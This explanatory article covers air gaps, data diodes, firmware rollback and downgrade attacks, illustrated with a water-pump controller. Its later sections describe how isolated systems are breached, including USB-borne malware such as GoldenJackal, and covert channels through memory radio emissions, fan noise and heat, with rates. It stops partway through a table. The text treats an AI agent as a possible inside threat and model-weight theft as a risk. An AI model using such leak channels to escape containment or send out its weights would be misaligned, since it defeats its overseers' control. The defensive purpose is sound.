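# Air-gapping and firmware rollback as safety measures for embedded devices and AI systems

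## What air-gapping and firmware rollback are for

Air-gapping and firmware rollback are safety measures for computers that control physical equipment, and both have counterparts for AI systems. An air gap keeps a computer or network physically disconnected from less trusted networks, which leaves no path in for an outside attacker and no path out for anything inside. Firmware rollback returns a device to an earlier version of its built-in software when a newer version fails or proves unsafe. The air gap limits how far harm can spread, and rollback repairs a device after harm has happened. The two measures can conflict, because an air gap makes a device harder to repair and rollback often restores software with a publicly known flaw.

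An embedded device is a computer built into other equipment to do a fixed job, such as the braking unit in a car or the programmable logic controller (PLC) that switches a pump on and off. Water utilities use PLCs to run the pumps that fill tanks and reservoirs and to control the rate of chemical dosing, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A PLC at a pumping station might start and stop two pumps according to the level in a tank and report to the utility's control room over a network. It might also run a small AI model that uses vibration and motor current readings to flag a pump that is likely to fail.

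The controller's firmware is the stored software that starts the device and runs its hardware. When the power comes on, the bootloader runs first, checks the rest of the firmware and starts it. The utility's own control program runs on top of the firmware. It is often written in a notation called ladder logic and holds rules such as the tank level at which the second pump starts. An attacker or a bad update can damage either layer, and restoring older firmware does not necessarily repair the control program.

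The bootloader's check usually relies on a digital signature. The manufacturer signs the firmware file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes this scheme in general form. If anyone alters the file, verification fails, so a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show that the file is recent or free of flaws. Firmware that the manufacturer signed five years ago normally still verifies today, which causes much of the difficulty with rollback.

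The AI model on the controller is also a file. It consists of model weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. This model only produces a warning. An AI agent is a model with access to tools that turn its output into actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing settings, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. If the utility allowed the fault-detecting model to shut down a pump and order a spare part, the model would be a simple agent, and it would matter much more which other computers it could reach.

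### Air gaps and network isolation

Shirey defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data crosses "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. A CISA glossary (2020) gives the same wording and credits it to CNSSI 4009-2015, a US government glossary for national security systems. An air gap in this sense still allows some data exchange, so the person with the disk can bring in malware as well as a repair.

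It is unclear whether "connected physically" covers radio links. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for the certificates behind secure websites, discussed how to define the term. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes one option, which was to add the words "or wirelessly". The addition is plainly needed for equipment like the pump controller. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* cites a count by the security firm Securin of 791 Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers that anyone could reach online. Research by another firm, Forescout, indicated that seven in ten of the exposed units were on mobile networks. Contractors often install the cellular modems for such connections, sometimes without documenting them properly. A utility could therefore wrongly believe that a controller with no network cable is air-gapped.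 The term is best kept for systems with no wired or wireless connection to a less trusted network.

Network isolation is weaker than an air gap because a physical path still exists and is closed only by software or configuration. A firewall, for example, passes only the traffic that its rules permit. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, covers computers that monitor or control physical processes. It describes firewalls as very flexible and as typically the main protection for such devices, and mentions the data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, as an alternative. It adds that safety considerations may require physical rather than logical separation. One mistaken rule, or an attacker who controls the firewall, can open an isolated network remotely. To defeat an air gap,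 someone usually has to carry something across it or install a connection.

Some sources use these terms more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", which separate systems on the same network by means such as encryption and access rules. This is network isolation, and calling it an air gap makes it sound more secure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance on protecting vital equipment during a crisis, uses "physical separation" to mean that two networks share no active equipment, such as switches or routers, and "isolation" to mean the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A utility might normally rely on firewalls and disconnect the cables when an attack begins, so an air gap can be temporary or permanent. In the same guidance, the Centre rates virtual networks, which divide one physical network into several by configuration alone, as "minimally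 effective" for separating vital systems from the rest, and accepts them only as an interim step.

### Rollback and the downgrade attack

Rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier version to recover from a problem. If the pump controller starts misreading the tank sensor about once a day after the manufacturer's update to firmware version 8, the utility can roll back to version 7, which worked.

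A downgrade attack is a firmware rollback done for a hostile purpose. An attacker installs version 5 because it has a flaw that version 6 fixed. The manufacturer signed version 5, so a bootloader that checks only the signature will start it. *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, from the connected-device security certification scheme PSA Certified, points out that exploiting a known flaw in old firmware is significantly easier than looking for a new one in current firmware, so attackers will typically try to undo updates.

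The word "rollback" can confuse newcomers because some security literature uses it to name an attack. A draft by Moran for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a requirement headed "Rollback attacks must be prevented", which is meant to stop a device from accepting old but valid firmware. PSA Certified uses "rollback" in both senses within one article. It presents "anti-rollback" as a security goal but says rollback should remain possible for recovery if someone with authority approves it.

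The two operations differ in authority and purpose, but version 5 of the firmware is the same file whether the utility's engineer or an intruder loads it. Many devices therefore keep an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that can only rise and that sets the oldest version the device will start. This counter can block the engineer as well as the intruder. NIST's baseline for connected devices, as quoted by PSA Certified, leaves the choice open: some organisations may want to be able to roll back in case an update disrupts critical applications, and others may prefer to rule out any return to a vulnerable version.

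Attackers have put older software on water equipment. An advisory published through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) describes a campaign against Unitronics controllers in late 2023. The issuing agencies link the campaign to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The intruders replaced the ladder logic with their own, renamed devices, "reset software versions to older versions" and disabled the functions for uploading and downloading programs. This was not a textbook downgrade attack, because the intruders already controlled the devices. According to the advisory, the renaming probably served to keep the owners out. The older software may have served the same purpose.

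### Three dangers

Most people think of an air gap as protection against an attacker reaching in from outside. Water utilities in the United States suffered severe attacks of this kind in the summer of 2026. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), utilities in at least seven states reported incidents in the days after 27 July. The attackers connected to Rockwell controllers exposed to the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, after which operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The attacks caused flooding and loss of pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports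 that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. TechRadar later reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone and similar incidents in at least 12 states.

According to TechRadar, these attackers did not need a conventional software vulnerability. Up-to-date firmware might not have kept them out, but they could not have reached a controller with no connection. The episode is good evidence for taking controllers off the open internet, but weaker evidence for air-gapping them, because the secure gateways, firewalls and strong passwords that the FBI and EPA recommended may well have been enough. Exposed devices are also becoming easier to find. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes attackers who use internet scanning services and AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable controllers.

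Harm can also start inside the system and move outward. Malicious software on the pump controller might contact its operator for instructions, or probe other machines at the utility. Stouffer and colleagues found that plants vary considerably in how they control outbound traffic, and advise making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. Shirey's glossary distinguishes an outside attack from an inside attack, in which an entity with legitimate access uses it in an unapproved way. An AI agent can fit the second description about as well as a dishonest employee can, whether or not it has intentions, because it starts inside with real permissions. AI developers who run some of their training and testing without internet access are guarding against this danger, among others. Theft is a related worry, because a copy of the model weights can't be retrieved once it has left the building.

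The remaining danger is that an update breaks or corrupts the device, which can happen without an attacker. The new version may contain a mistake, or the power may fail while the device is writing the file. Industrial plants can tolerate few such accidents because some must run almost continuously, with only short windows for maintenance. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to try patches on a test system first whenever possible, and to have a recovery plan for each component before patching it.

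An air gap is meant to stop outsiders from reaching a system over a network and to stop the system from reaching out. It does almost nothing against a faulty update, which does the same damage when a technician carries it in on a disk. At most, the delay helps if other owners happen to discover the fault first. Rollback deals with a faulty update directly, by restoring an earlier version of the firmware. It can also help after an intrusion by replacing firmware that the attacker has altered, but it does not close the path the attacker used or reverse effects outside the device, such as a flooded building or a stolen file.

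An air gap is thus for containment and rollback is for recovery, and emergency planning for infrastructure follows the same division. CISA's CI Fortify programme has isolation and recovery as its two planning goals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Containment generally has to come first, because if the utility restores the pump controller while the attacker can still reach it, the attacker can repeat the attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the safe rebuilding of compromised systems as one of the benefits of isolation. The restored copy also has to be sound. At least one organisation in the July 2026 attacks found that its controllers' project files, which hold the control program, had changed, and the FBI and EPA told owners to check backups for malicious logic before using them.

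### The conflict on one pump controller

If the utility permanently disconnects its pump controller, removing both the network cable and the modem, an attacker in another country can no longer change its password. But the control room can no longer see the tank level, and a warning from the fault-detecting model reaches nobody until a technician visits. The controller also stops receiving the manufacturer's repairs over the network. That loss is serious for a device with a long working life. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz write in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* that keeping such devices secure over their service lifetime requires a way to update them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists systems "falling out of patch", reduced external visibility and infected removable media among the risks of isolated operation.

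The risk from missed patches depends on how long the controller stays disconnected. During that time, a flaw in its network login is of little use to a remote attacker. When the utility reconnects it, every flaw the manufacturer has fixed in the meantime becomes reachable at once, and descriptions of many of them may already be public. CISA wants operators to plan for running in isolation for weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

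Rollback has a similar problem, because removing a faulty update also removes its fixes. If version 8, which misreads the tank sensor, also closed a security hole in the controller's remote login, going back to version 7 corrects the readings but reopens the hole. Staying on version 8 leaves the pumps acting on false readings, which might overflow the tank or run it dry. If the manufacturer also supplied new model weights with version 8, version 7 may not give the updated model data in the form it needs.

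The better choice depends largely on whether the controller is connected. If anyone can reach it over the internet, reopening a known hole in the login could be worse than the sensor fault. If it is disconnected, the old hole matters much less, so the utility could reasonably return to version 7, keep the controller offline and wait for version 9. Someone would then have to bring version 9 to the station on a disk or memory stick after scanning it for malicious code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the machine used for scanning may not have received its own updates.

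## How an air gap is built and how data crosses it

Building an air gap mostly means finding existing connections and preventing new ones. For the pump controller, the utility would have to account for the network cable, the cellular modem, any radio link to the tank sensor and the socket where technicians plug in their laptops. Some data will still have to reach the controller, even if only an occasional firmware repair, so a workable air gap also needs a controlled way to move data across it.

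### Removing connections and checking that none remain

Radio links are the easiest to overlook. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from network diagrams yet still form part of the network's edge. Radio signals also travel beyond the site boundary, so fences and locks do not protect them. Some equipment arrives with radios the buyer did not ask for, and the NCSC advises buyers to find out what technologies each product contains. Taking out the radio module or modem removes the path, whereas switching the radio off in the settings is only network isolation, because a reset or later update could switch it on again.

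The isolated network then needs its own cables and switches. Stouffer and colleagues accept virtual networks as a cheap way to divide a plant, but advise operators to consider physically separate switches for highly critical devices, such as those supporting safety systems. They also suggest colour-coding cables, connectors and conduits, because a technician can accidentally join two networks by plugging a cable into the wrong socket.

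NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) advises operators to disable unnecessary ports, either in software or with port locks, epoxy or locked cabinets. Epoxy won't be removed by accident, but it also prevents technicians from using the port for repairs. Disabling functions in software can block communication that the device needs. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of an operator who disables all external communication on a PLC, which cuts it off from the screens that staff use to run it. They recommend extensive testing before a device goes into service.

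Physical security matters as much as locking the ports, because a person who gets into a control room can often get into the systems there. Stouffer and colleagues describe a remote site protected only by a padlock and minimal electronic surveillance, where an intruder could reach a whole segment of the plant's network. Many pumping stations probably fit that description. Networks that hold secrets may also need a separate power supply, because equipment can leak signals onto shared wiring, but a water utility would rarely have reason to install one.

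Someone then has to check that the gap is real. The security firm Tripwire reports that it usually finds unapproved outside connections in its assessments. It says control engineers made most of them for harmless reasons, such as to avoid carrying files to the plant by hand, meaning them to be temporary, and then forgot to remove them. Tripwire sells network monitoring and gives no counts, so its claim deserves some caution, but the undocumented modems on American water controllers fit the same pattern.

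No single check finds every connection. A person can trace the cables and search for radio signals on site. The NCSC recommends regular scans, from outside, of every public internet address the organisation owns, including addresses it believes are unused. These scans will miss a modem on a contractor's mobile account, so the NCSC suggests including the addresses of third parties that provide connections. Recording traffic inside the plant also helps, because control systems send much the same messages every day, as Stouffer and colleagues note, and a message to an unfamiliar destination tends to stand out. However, a forgotten modem that sends nothing during the recording will not show up. The utility has to repeat all these checks after maintenance work.

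### Degrees of separation

Most plants use something weaker than a full air gap so that useful data can get through. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What enforces the separation | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Software rules on a device that joins both networks | Any traffic the rules permit, including attacks hidden inside it |
| Buffer network | Firewall rules on both sides of a set of intermediary computers | Data and remote sessions that the intermediaries relay |
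| Data diode | Hardware that can carry a signal one way only | Anything at all in the permitted direction |
| Air gap | The absence of any wired or wireless link | Whatever people carry across, and signals such as heat or radio emissions that equipment was never meant to send |

Stouffer and colleagues point out that many industrial protocols have known weaknesses, which an attacker might exploit through even a well-configured firewall by using traffic it permits. A firewall also can't stop a worm already spreading among machines on the same side. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to block everything by default and permit only listed exceptions. Plants often don't know which traffic they need, so an operator may first have to allow and record all of it for a while, which sometimes reveals undocumented communication.

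A buffer network, usually called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, removes the direct route into the plant. In a typical use described by the NCSC, the plant copies its production records to a second database in the buffer network, and office staff query the copy, so no office computer contacts the plant. A supplier making a repair connects to an intermediary in the buffer network, which relays the session to the equipment. The NCSC also wants connections to start from inside the plant, so that no port on the plant's boundary accepts incoming connections. An attacker who takes over the intermediary still needs further steps to reach a controller, but could misuse any sessions it relays.

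*CI Fortify: Advice for Isolating Vital Systems* ranks physical isolation first, as "the most effective form of protection", followed by one-way gateways, data diodes and cross-domain solutions, according to the passage reproduced in Waterfall Security's *Advice for isolating vital systems*. The same passage says that physical isolation will probably force staff to use manual processes while it lasts. According to OPSWAT, the Australian Signals Directorate led the release of this guidance in July 2026, and its American, British and Canadian counterparts co-published it. OPSWAT and Waterfall Security both sell products in the second rank, so they had no commercial reason to put physical isolation first.

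The protection a diode gives depends on which way it points. An outward diode at the pump station lets readings reach the control room and blocks any command from coming back, but a thief inside the network could still send data out. An inward diode lets data in and blocks it from leaving. NATO's *SINA OneWay H*, a catalogue entry for one such product, describes moving unclassified data from the internet into a SECRET network. Malware could enter through that link, but secrets could not leave through it. A plant operator mainly worried about sabotage therefore needs an outward diode, while an organisation mainly worried about theft, for example of model weights, needs an inward one.

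Some organisations install one diode in each direction. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it much harder for an attacker to break in and extract information over the same path. The NCSC, however, calls a pair of diodes an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted data and manages the two flows. These positions are compatible, because separate paths do hinder an attacker, but together they form a two-way connection whose safety depends on software that reads hostile input.

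For two-way exchange, the NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution, a set of controls built around one data flow, with hardware that checks the structure of incoming content before any software reads it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists data diodes and content filters among the usual components. A diode guarantees that data flows in only one direction but does not check whether the content is safe.

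A plant under threat can cut its other links but leave an outward diode running, so the control room can still monitor the equipment. The NCSC adds that staff may then need to check that incoming readings fall within the expected range.

### How a data diode works

In the usual optical design, the sending side has a light source and no detector, the receiving side has a detector and no light source, and one optical fibre joins them. The receiving side cannot send anything back, whatever software it runs. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* notes that a person could make a crude version by clipping the return wire in a pair of serial cables. According to Owl, which makes data diodes, the hard part is making such a link fast and reliable. The hardware is worthwhile because, as the NCSC explains, a configuration mistake cannot make the link two-way.

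Most ordinary file transfers need a two-way link. The sending computer opens a conversation, waits for a reply, and expects the other side to confirm the data as it arrives. Across a diode no reply ever comes, so the transfer would stall at the first step. Diode makers solve this with a proxy, an intermediary computer, on each side:

1. The source computer sends the file to the first proxy in the ordinary two-way manner, and the proxy confirms receipt.
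2. The first proxy repackages the file in a one-way protocol and sends it through the diode. Many designs use UDP, a standard protocol that sends packets without waiting for confirmation.
3. The second proxy collects the packets, rebuilds the file and delivers it on its own network, again in the ordinary two-way manner.

The source computer's "transfer complete" message therefore confirms only that the file reached the first proxy. The second proxy can detect a missing packet, such as from a gap in the numbering, but it cannot request a replacement. Because the first proxy receives no reports of lost packets, it has to send enough extra data in advance to make up for them.

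The simplest method is to send every packet more than once. Suppose the first proxy sends k copies of each packet, and the link loses each copy independently with probability q. A packet is lost only if all k copies are lost, which has probability q^k, so a file of N packets loses N × q^k packets on average.

A file of N = 1,000,000 packets is about one gigabyte at 1,000 bytes per packet. If the probability of losing a packet is q = 0.0001, an average of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 packets are lost with one copy, and 1,000,000 × 0.0001² = 0.01 with two. For firmware, the chance of receiving a complete file matters more than the average loss, because the signature check fails if even one packet is missing. With k copies, that chance is (1 − q^k)^N, which is practically zero for one copy and about 99% for two. A third copy reduces the failure rate to about one in a million. Each copy takes about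 eight seconds to send at one gigabit per second, the top speed in the NATO catalogue entry.

Error correction achieves the same result with much less extra data. The first proxy could divide the file into blocks of 1,000 packets and calculate ten repair packets for each block. With an ideal code, any 1,000 of the 1,010 packets are enough to rebuild the block. At the same loss rate, a block loses about 0.1 packets on average. It fails only if it loses eleven or more, which almost never happens if losses are independent. The repair packets add 1% to the data, compared with 100% for a second copy.

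Real losses are often not independent. *packetloss explained*, a page from an open-source diode project, reports that most loss happens at the receiving machine, when the program there cannot read the queue of arriving packets fast enough and the operating system discards the overflow. One overflow can drop many packets in a row, including both copies of a packet if the proxy sends them one after the other. If both copies were always lost together, sending two would leave the same 100 packets missing as sending one. Sending the second copy only after the whole file has been sent once makes this less likely. The project's suggestions include slower sending, faster processing at the receiving end and error correction. It adds that a larger queue helps only with small bursts.

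Some products give up strict one-way flow for convenience. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that returns status codes, so the sender learns whether a transfer succeeded. The codes help users when something goes wrong, but an attacker on the receiving side might be able to send a slow, hidden message back through the pattern of successes and errors. Such a product is better classed as network isolation than as a data diode.

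### One file through a transfer station

When version 9 of the pump controller's firmware comes out, a technician will have to carry it to the disconnected controller on a memory stick. Staff should first check the stick and its files at a transfer station, a computer kept separate from the isolated network. NIST recommends that organisations buy and label their own sticks, treat all others as untrusted, and reformat a stick before using it on different equipment.

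The station first scans the stick for malware. The scan catches files that resemble known malware but often misses new kinds. Firmware is especially hard to scan. OPSWAT, which sells scanning products, concedes that firmware bundles are difficult or impossible for ordinary security tools to inspect because of their size, structure or opacity. A clean result therefore shows mainly that the stick carries no familiar malware alongside version 9. Everfox, another vendor, explains that a malformed file might also exploit a flaw in the scanner and give an attacker control of it, which is a good reason to keep the station off the isolated network.

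The next step is to check that the file is authentic. NIST advises comparing hashes when files pass between organisations. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. Comparing hashes shows whether the file was damaged or replaced in transit, as long as the expected hash arrived by a separate route. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it. The manufacturer's signature is stronger proof of origin, though version 5 would pass that check too. Neither check will catch a mistake in version 9 or malicious code added before the manufacturer signed it.

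A person then approves or refuses the transfer. NIST wants organisations to reserve such approvals for specific people and purposes. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), a file that fails a security check goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it. A reviewer can notice things that a scanner can't detect, such as that the file is version 5, that it belongs to a different controller, or that nobody scheduled an update this month. But the reviewer can't see what the code does, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever the scanner passed.

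The technician takes the stick to the pumping station and loads the file. NIST recommends write-protecting the stick when a computer only needs to read from it, which stops malware on the isolated side from copying itself or any data onto the stick. Allowlisting restricts a computer to approved storage devices, and staff get an alert when someone inserts a device. These measures are better at catching an unknown stick than an approved one that someone has tampered with on the way. The controller's bootloader verifies the signature again, which guards against a swap after the station's check but can miss the same problems as that check.

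Finally, staff record the transfer. Ideally, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the log includes who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. The Directorate requires organisations to verify part of the log at least monthly, and all of it for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. Reviewers can use the log to spot an employee who imports files unusually often or at odd hours, but only after the transfers have happened. The log doesn't cover sticks that bypassed the station, so finding those requires comparing it with the insertion alerts from the plant's own computers.

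The stick may carry back diagnostic records for the manufacturer, so NIST recommends scanning it both before and after use. For exports from its most sensitive systems, the Directorate also requires a trusted person's digital signature and a keyword search of all text, though the search will not find encrypted information.

### What NIST recommends, and why plants connected anyway

NIST Special Publication 800-82 Revision 3, by Stouffer and colleagues, advises industrial operators to group devices into levels or zones and control the traffic between them, rather than put an air gap around everything. One common scheme, the Purdue model, runs from sensors and actuators at Level 0 to business systems at Levels 4 and 5. Firewall rules should permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so an office computer at Level 4 could not contact a controller at Level 1. A one-way gateway between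 Levels 2 and 3 may protect everything below it from an incident above. The publication does recommend keeping one item, the plan for responding to an attack, on an air-gapped system or on paper, so that staff can still read it during an attack.

NIST began work on a fourth revision in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) but has not yet issued a draft. The proposed additions include guidance on cloud services, 5G and AI, so the agency evidently expects industrial equipment to become more connected.

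Industrial systems started out isolated. According to Stouffer and colleagues, they used their own protocols and specialised hardware, and their designers did not expect them to be connected to outside networks. Plants later adopted standard computers and network protocols, which made connection easy, and businesses connected their systems to cut costs and make decisions faster. Because the equipment lasts a long time, many controllers designed for an isolated network ended up on a connected one.

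Production data was one large reason. Managers want to know how much a plant is making, and engineers want measurements that show a machine wearing out before it fails. The pump station's fault-detecting model serves the second purpose. Updates were another reason, since a manufacturer can deliver a repair over a network without sending anyone to the site. Remote maintenance lets one specialist look after equipment in many places, which helps a utility whose pumps are spread over a county.

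These needs call for different connections. Production data only has to travel outwards, so a diode can carry it. Updates only have to travel inwards, and a transfer station can handle them if the utility accepts the delay. Remote maintenance is harder because the specialist must see the equipment and send it commands, and no one-way device allows both.

The NCSC asks operators to write a business case before setting up such a connection, covering what the link is for, what a compromise could do, and whether the plant would come to depend on outside services that make it harder to isolate later. It also recommends opening the link only when someone needs it. A maintenance link that the utility opens for two hours a month is exposed to attackers about 0.3% of the time. This limit gives less protection if the specialist's laptop carries the malware, because the laptop is connected during those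 two hours.

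## How isolated systems are breached and how they leak

A technician's laptop can defeat an air gap even if a utility allows no remote maintenance. The laptop spends most of its time on other networks, where it is used for email and downloads, and the technician then plugs it into a pump controller with no firewall in between. If the laptop's Wi-Fi or mobile connection stays on, an attacker who controls the laptop can reach the controller until the technician unplugs the cable.

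Attackers have got into isolated systems through USB sticks, suppliers, insiders and connections that the owner had lost track of. In the known cases, they mostly used USB sticks to get data out as well, but researchers have shown that a computer can also leak data through its radio emissions, sound, light, heat or power use.

### Overlooked connections

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed the control systems security programme at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, the department had never found a control network separate from the company's office network. On average it found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250.

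An operator with 11 connections who found and removed ten would still have left an attacker a way in. The count covers only links to the office network, so a modem that connected a controller directly to the internet would have been an additional route.

McGurk did not say how many of these connections the owners knew about, and some were presumably deliberate links for production data. The sample was not random either, because the department assessed companies that asked for it, according to eWeek. Those companies may have had worse networks than average, or more careful managers. The testimony is good evidence that real separation was rare in American industry in 2011, but weaker evidence of how often owners wrongly believed their networks were separate. The undocumented cellular modems on American water controllers suggest that the problem persists.

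### Suppliers and insiders

A supplier can bring in malicious code through the approved route. If an attacker tampers with version 9 of the pump firmware before the manufacturer signs it, the transfer station will probably pass it and the bootloader will start it.

Hardware can also carry an attack. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) cites a leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, that included USB hardware for covert remote access to a computer. Such a device can contain its own radio, so the computer may no longer be air-gapped even if its owner thinks it is. Guri also cites a 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* claim that China had used a tiny implanted chip to infiltrate almost 30 companies, including Apple. Apple denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced such a chip, so the claim is poor evidence that these attacks happen.

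Insiders may not need malware. Guri's examples include Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked classified NSA files, and a worker who stole design information on American nuclear submarines and hid the memory card in a peanut butter sandwich. An air gap does little against someone who works inside it. Approvals and transfer logs where data crosses the gap help more, though they can't stop someone from pocketing a memory card.

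### Malware that travels on USB sticks

In 2008, the worm agent.btz reached classified US military networks on an infected USB stick that an employee was tricked into using, then spread to other computers on those networks. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked industrial control systems, including those of a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It spread through infected USB sticks and by other means, and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers. One flaw, in how Windows handled shortcut files, let the worm run without anyone opening a file.

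The security firm ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malicious programs built to attack air-gapped networks and counted 17 over about 15 years. All 17 ran on Windows and used USB sticks to carry data across the gap. Every set was built at least partly for espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET attributes them all to the kind of well-resourced groups that governments run or sponsor.

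The programs started running on the isolated computer in one of three ways. Some exploited a flaw that ran them automatically, as Stuxnet did. Others ran when a user opened a document or installer without knowing it had been doctored. Someone with access to the computer deliberately started the rest. ESET distinguishes "connected" malware, which an attacker operates remotely through an infected computer that has internet access, from the rarer "offline" kind, which seems to need an accomplice on site to prepare the USB stick and collect the results.

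About half of the 17 could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance which files to steal and could not change the instructions later. Most of the others accepted a few simple commands, such as copying files whose names match a pattern.

ESET counted only malware with a hidden offline method of communicating between the isolated computer and the attacker, which partly explains why every case it found involved a USB stick. An attack that came in on a maintenance laptop, did its damage and never reported back would not have been counted. The study is strong evidence about how spies have moved data across air gaps, but it does not show that USB sticks are the only way in. Nor does its finding about Windows mean that devices without Windows are safe, because the laptop used to program a pump controller often runs Windows even though the controller does not.

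The most detailed recent case is a group called GoldenJackal. In 2024 ESET reported that the group had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and had repeatedly targeted a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. It built a separate set of tools for each campaign, which ESET considers unusual given how much work such tools take. ESET reconstructed the embassy attack as follows:

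1. Someone inserts a USB stick into an infected computer that has internet access, and the malware copies itself to the stick.
2. The stick goes into an isolated computer. The malware probably looks like an ordinary folder, and a user opens it.
3. The malware installs itself and writes a description of the isolated computer to the stick.
4. When the stick returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the description to the attackers' server and receives further programs to put on the stick.
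5. On the stick's next visit to the isolated computer, those programs run without anyone opening anything.

ESET inferred part of this. It never found the component that first spread to the stick, so it based its account on a similar tool that the group used later. It also did not find the component that copied stolen files onto the stick, although it found one on the connected side that collected them. It does not know how the internet-connected computers became infected.

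The attack depends on a stick that travels back and forth. The attackers would receive their first stolen files only after the stick's second return from the isolated computer, so at one round trip a week they would wait about two weeks. Write-protecting the stick on the isolated side prevents malware from copying files onto it, although malware can still get in. Using separate sticks for imports and exports also works, provided that nobody mixes them up.

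Missing updates make these attacks easier. More than three quarters of the 17 sets of malware used malicious shortcut files or Windows' automatic start feature for removable drives to get in or to spread. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the ten years before the study, but an isolated computer gets these fixes only when someone carries them in. ESET also recommends up-to-date security software on isolated machines. The firm sells such software, but the advice is sensible for any Windows computer that accepts USB sticks.

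### How a computer can signal without a connection

A covert channel passes information through something not designed to carry it. Even after the owner has removed a computer's transmitter, malware can control how hard the computer's parts work, and working parts give off radio waves, noise, light and heat. If the malware makes a part alternate between busy and idle in a chosen pattern, a nearby instrument can record the pattern and turn it back into ones and zeros.

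Many of the published experiments come from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes how a computer's memory can be used as a radio transmitter. Moving data between the processor and the memory chips causes rapid changes in current, which give off weak radio waves. In the simplest version, a burst of memory activity stands for a one and a pause stands for a zero. Each message starts with a fixed pattern of alternating ones and zeros so that the receiver can recognise it and match its timing. As with a data diode, the receiver cannot reply, so it cannot request lost data again.

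Sound can leak data in a similar way. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) changed the speed of a computer's cooling fans to produce two tones, which can stand for zero and one. The frequency of a fan's main tone, in cycles per second, should equal the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute and divided by 60. A seven-blade fan should therefore hum at about 117 cycles per second at 1,000 revolutions per minute, and at about 187 at 1,600. The measured tones were closer together, at about 145 and 170, but a phone could still tell them apart.

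The speed of a channel depends largely on how quickly the part sending the signal can change its activity. A fan takes seconds to speed up or slow down, so each bit took about four seconds at best. Memory traffic can start and stop within a millisecond. Background noise also limits speed, because shorter signals are harder for the receiver to pick out. When Guri sent data from memory at 5,000 bits a second or more, more than 5% of the bits usually arrived wrong.

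Researchers have also used keyboard lights and small changes in screen brightness to signal to a camera. In the BitWhisper experiment, two adjacent computers exchanged data slowly by heating up and sensing each other's temperature changes. In PowerHammer, data left through the power lines. Programs that share a processor can also signal to each other through its timing, which matters for AI agents on the same machine but does not carry data across an air gap.

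### What the experiments measured

The table compares five experiments. Two are already described above. In the third, *COVID-bit*, Guri varied the load on the processor to make the power supply emit low-frequency radio waves. *DiskFiltration* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) used the noise of a hard drive's moving arm. It also reports the results of a 2013 experiment by Hanspach and Goetz, who sent sound near the upper limit of human hearing from one computer's speakers to another's microphone. The last column gives the calculated time to send a 4,096-bit encryption key at the top rate.

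| Experiment | Carrier | Range | Top rate | Receiver | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guri's *RAMBO* | Radio waves from memory | 3 m at the top rate, 7 m at 100 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | Software-defined radio with an antenna | 4 seconds |
| Guri's *COVID-bit* | Low-frequency radio waves from the power supply | About 2 m | 1,000 bits a second | Phone or laptop with a small added antenna | 4 seconds |
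| Hanspach and Goetz | Near-ultrasound from speakers | 19.7 m | 20 bits a second | Another computer's microphone | 3.4 minutes |
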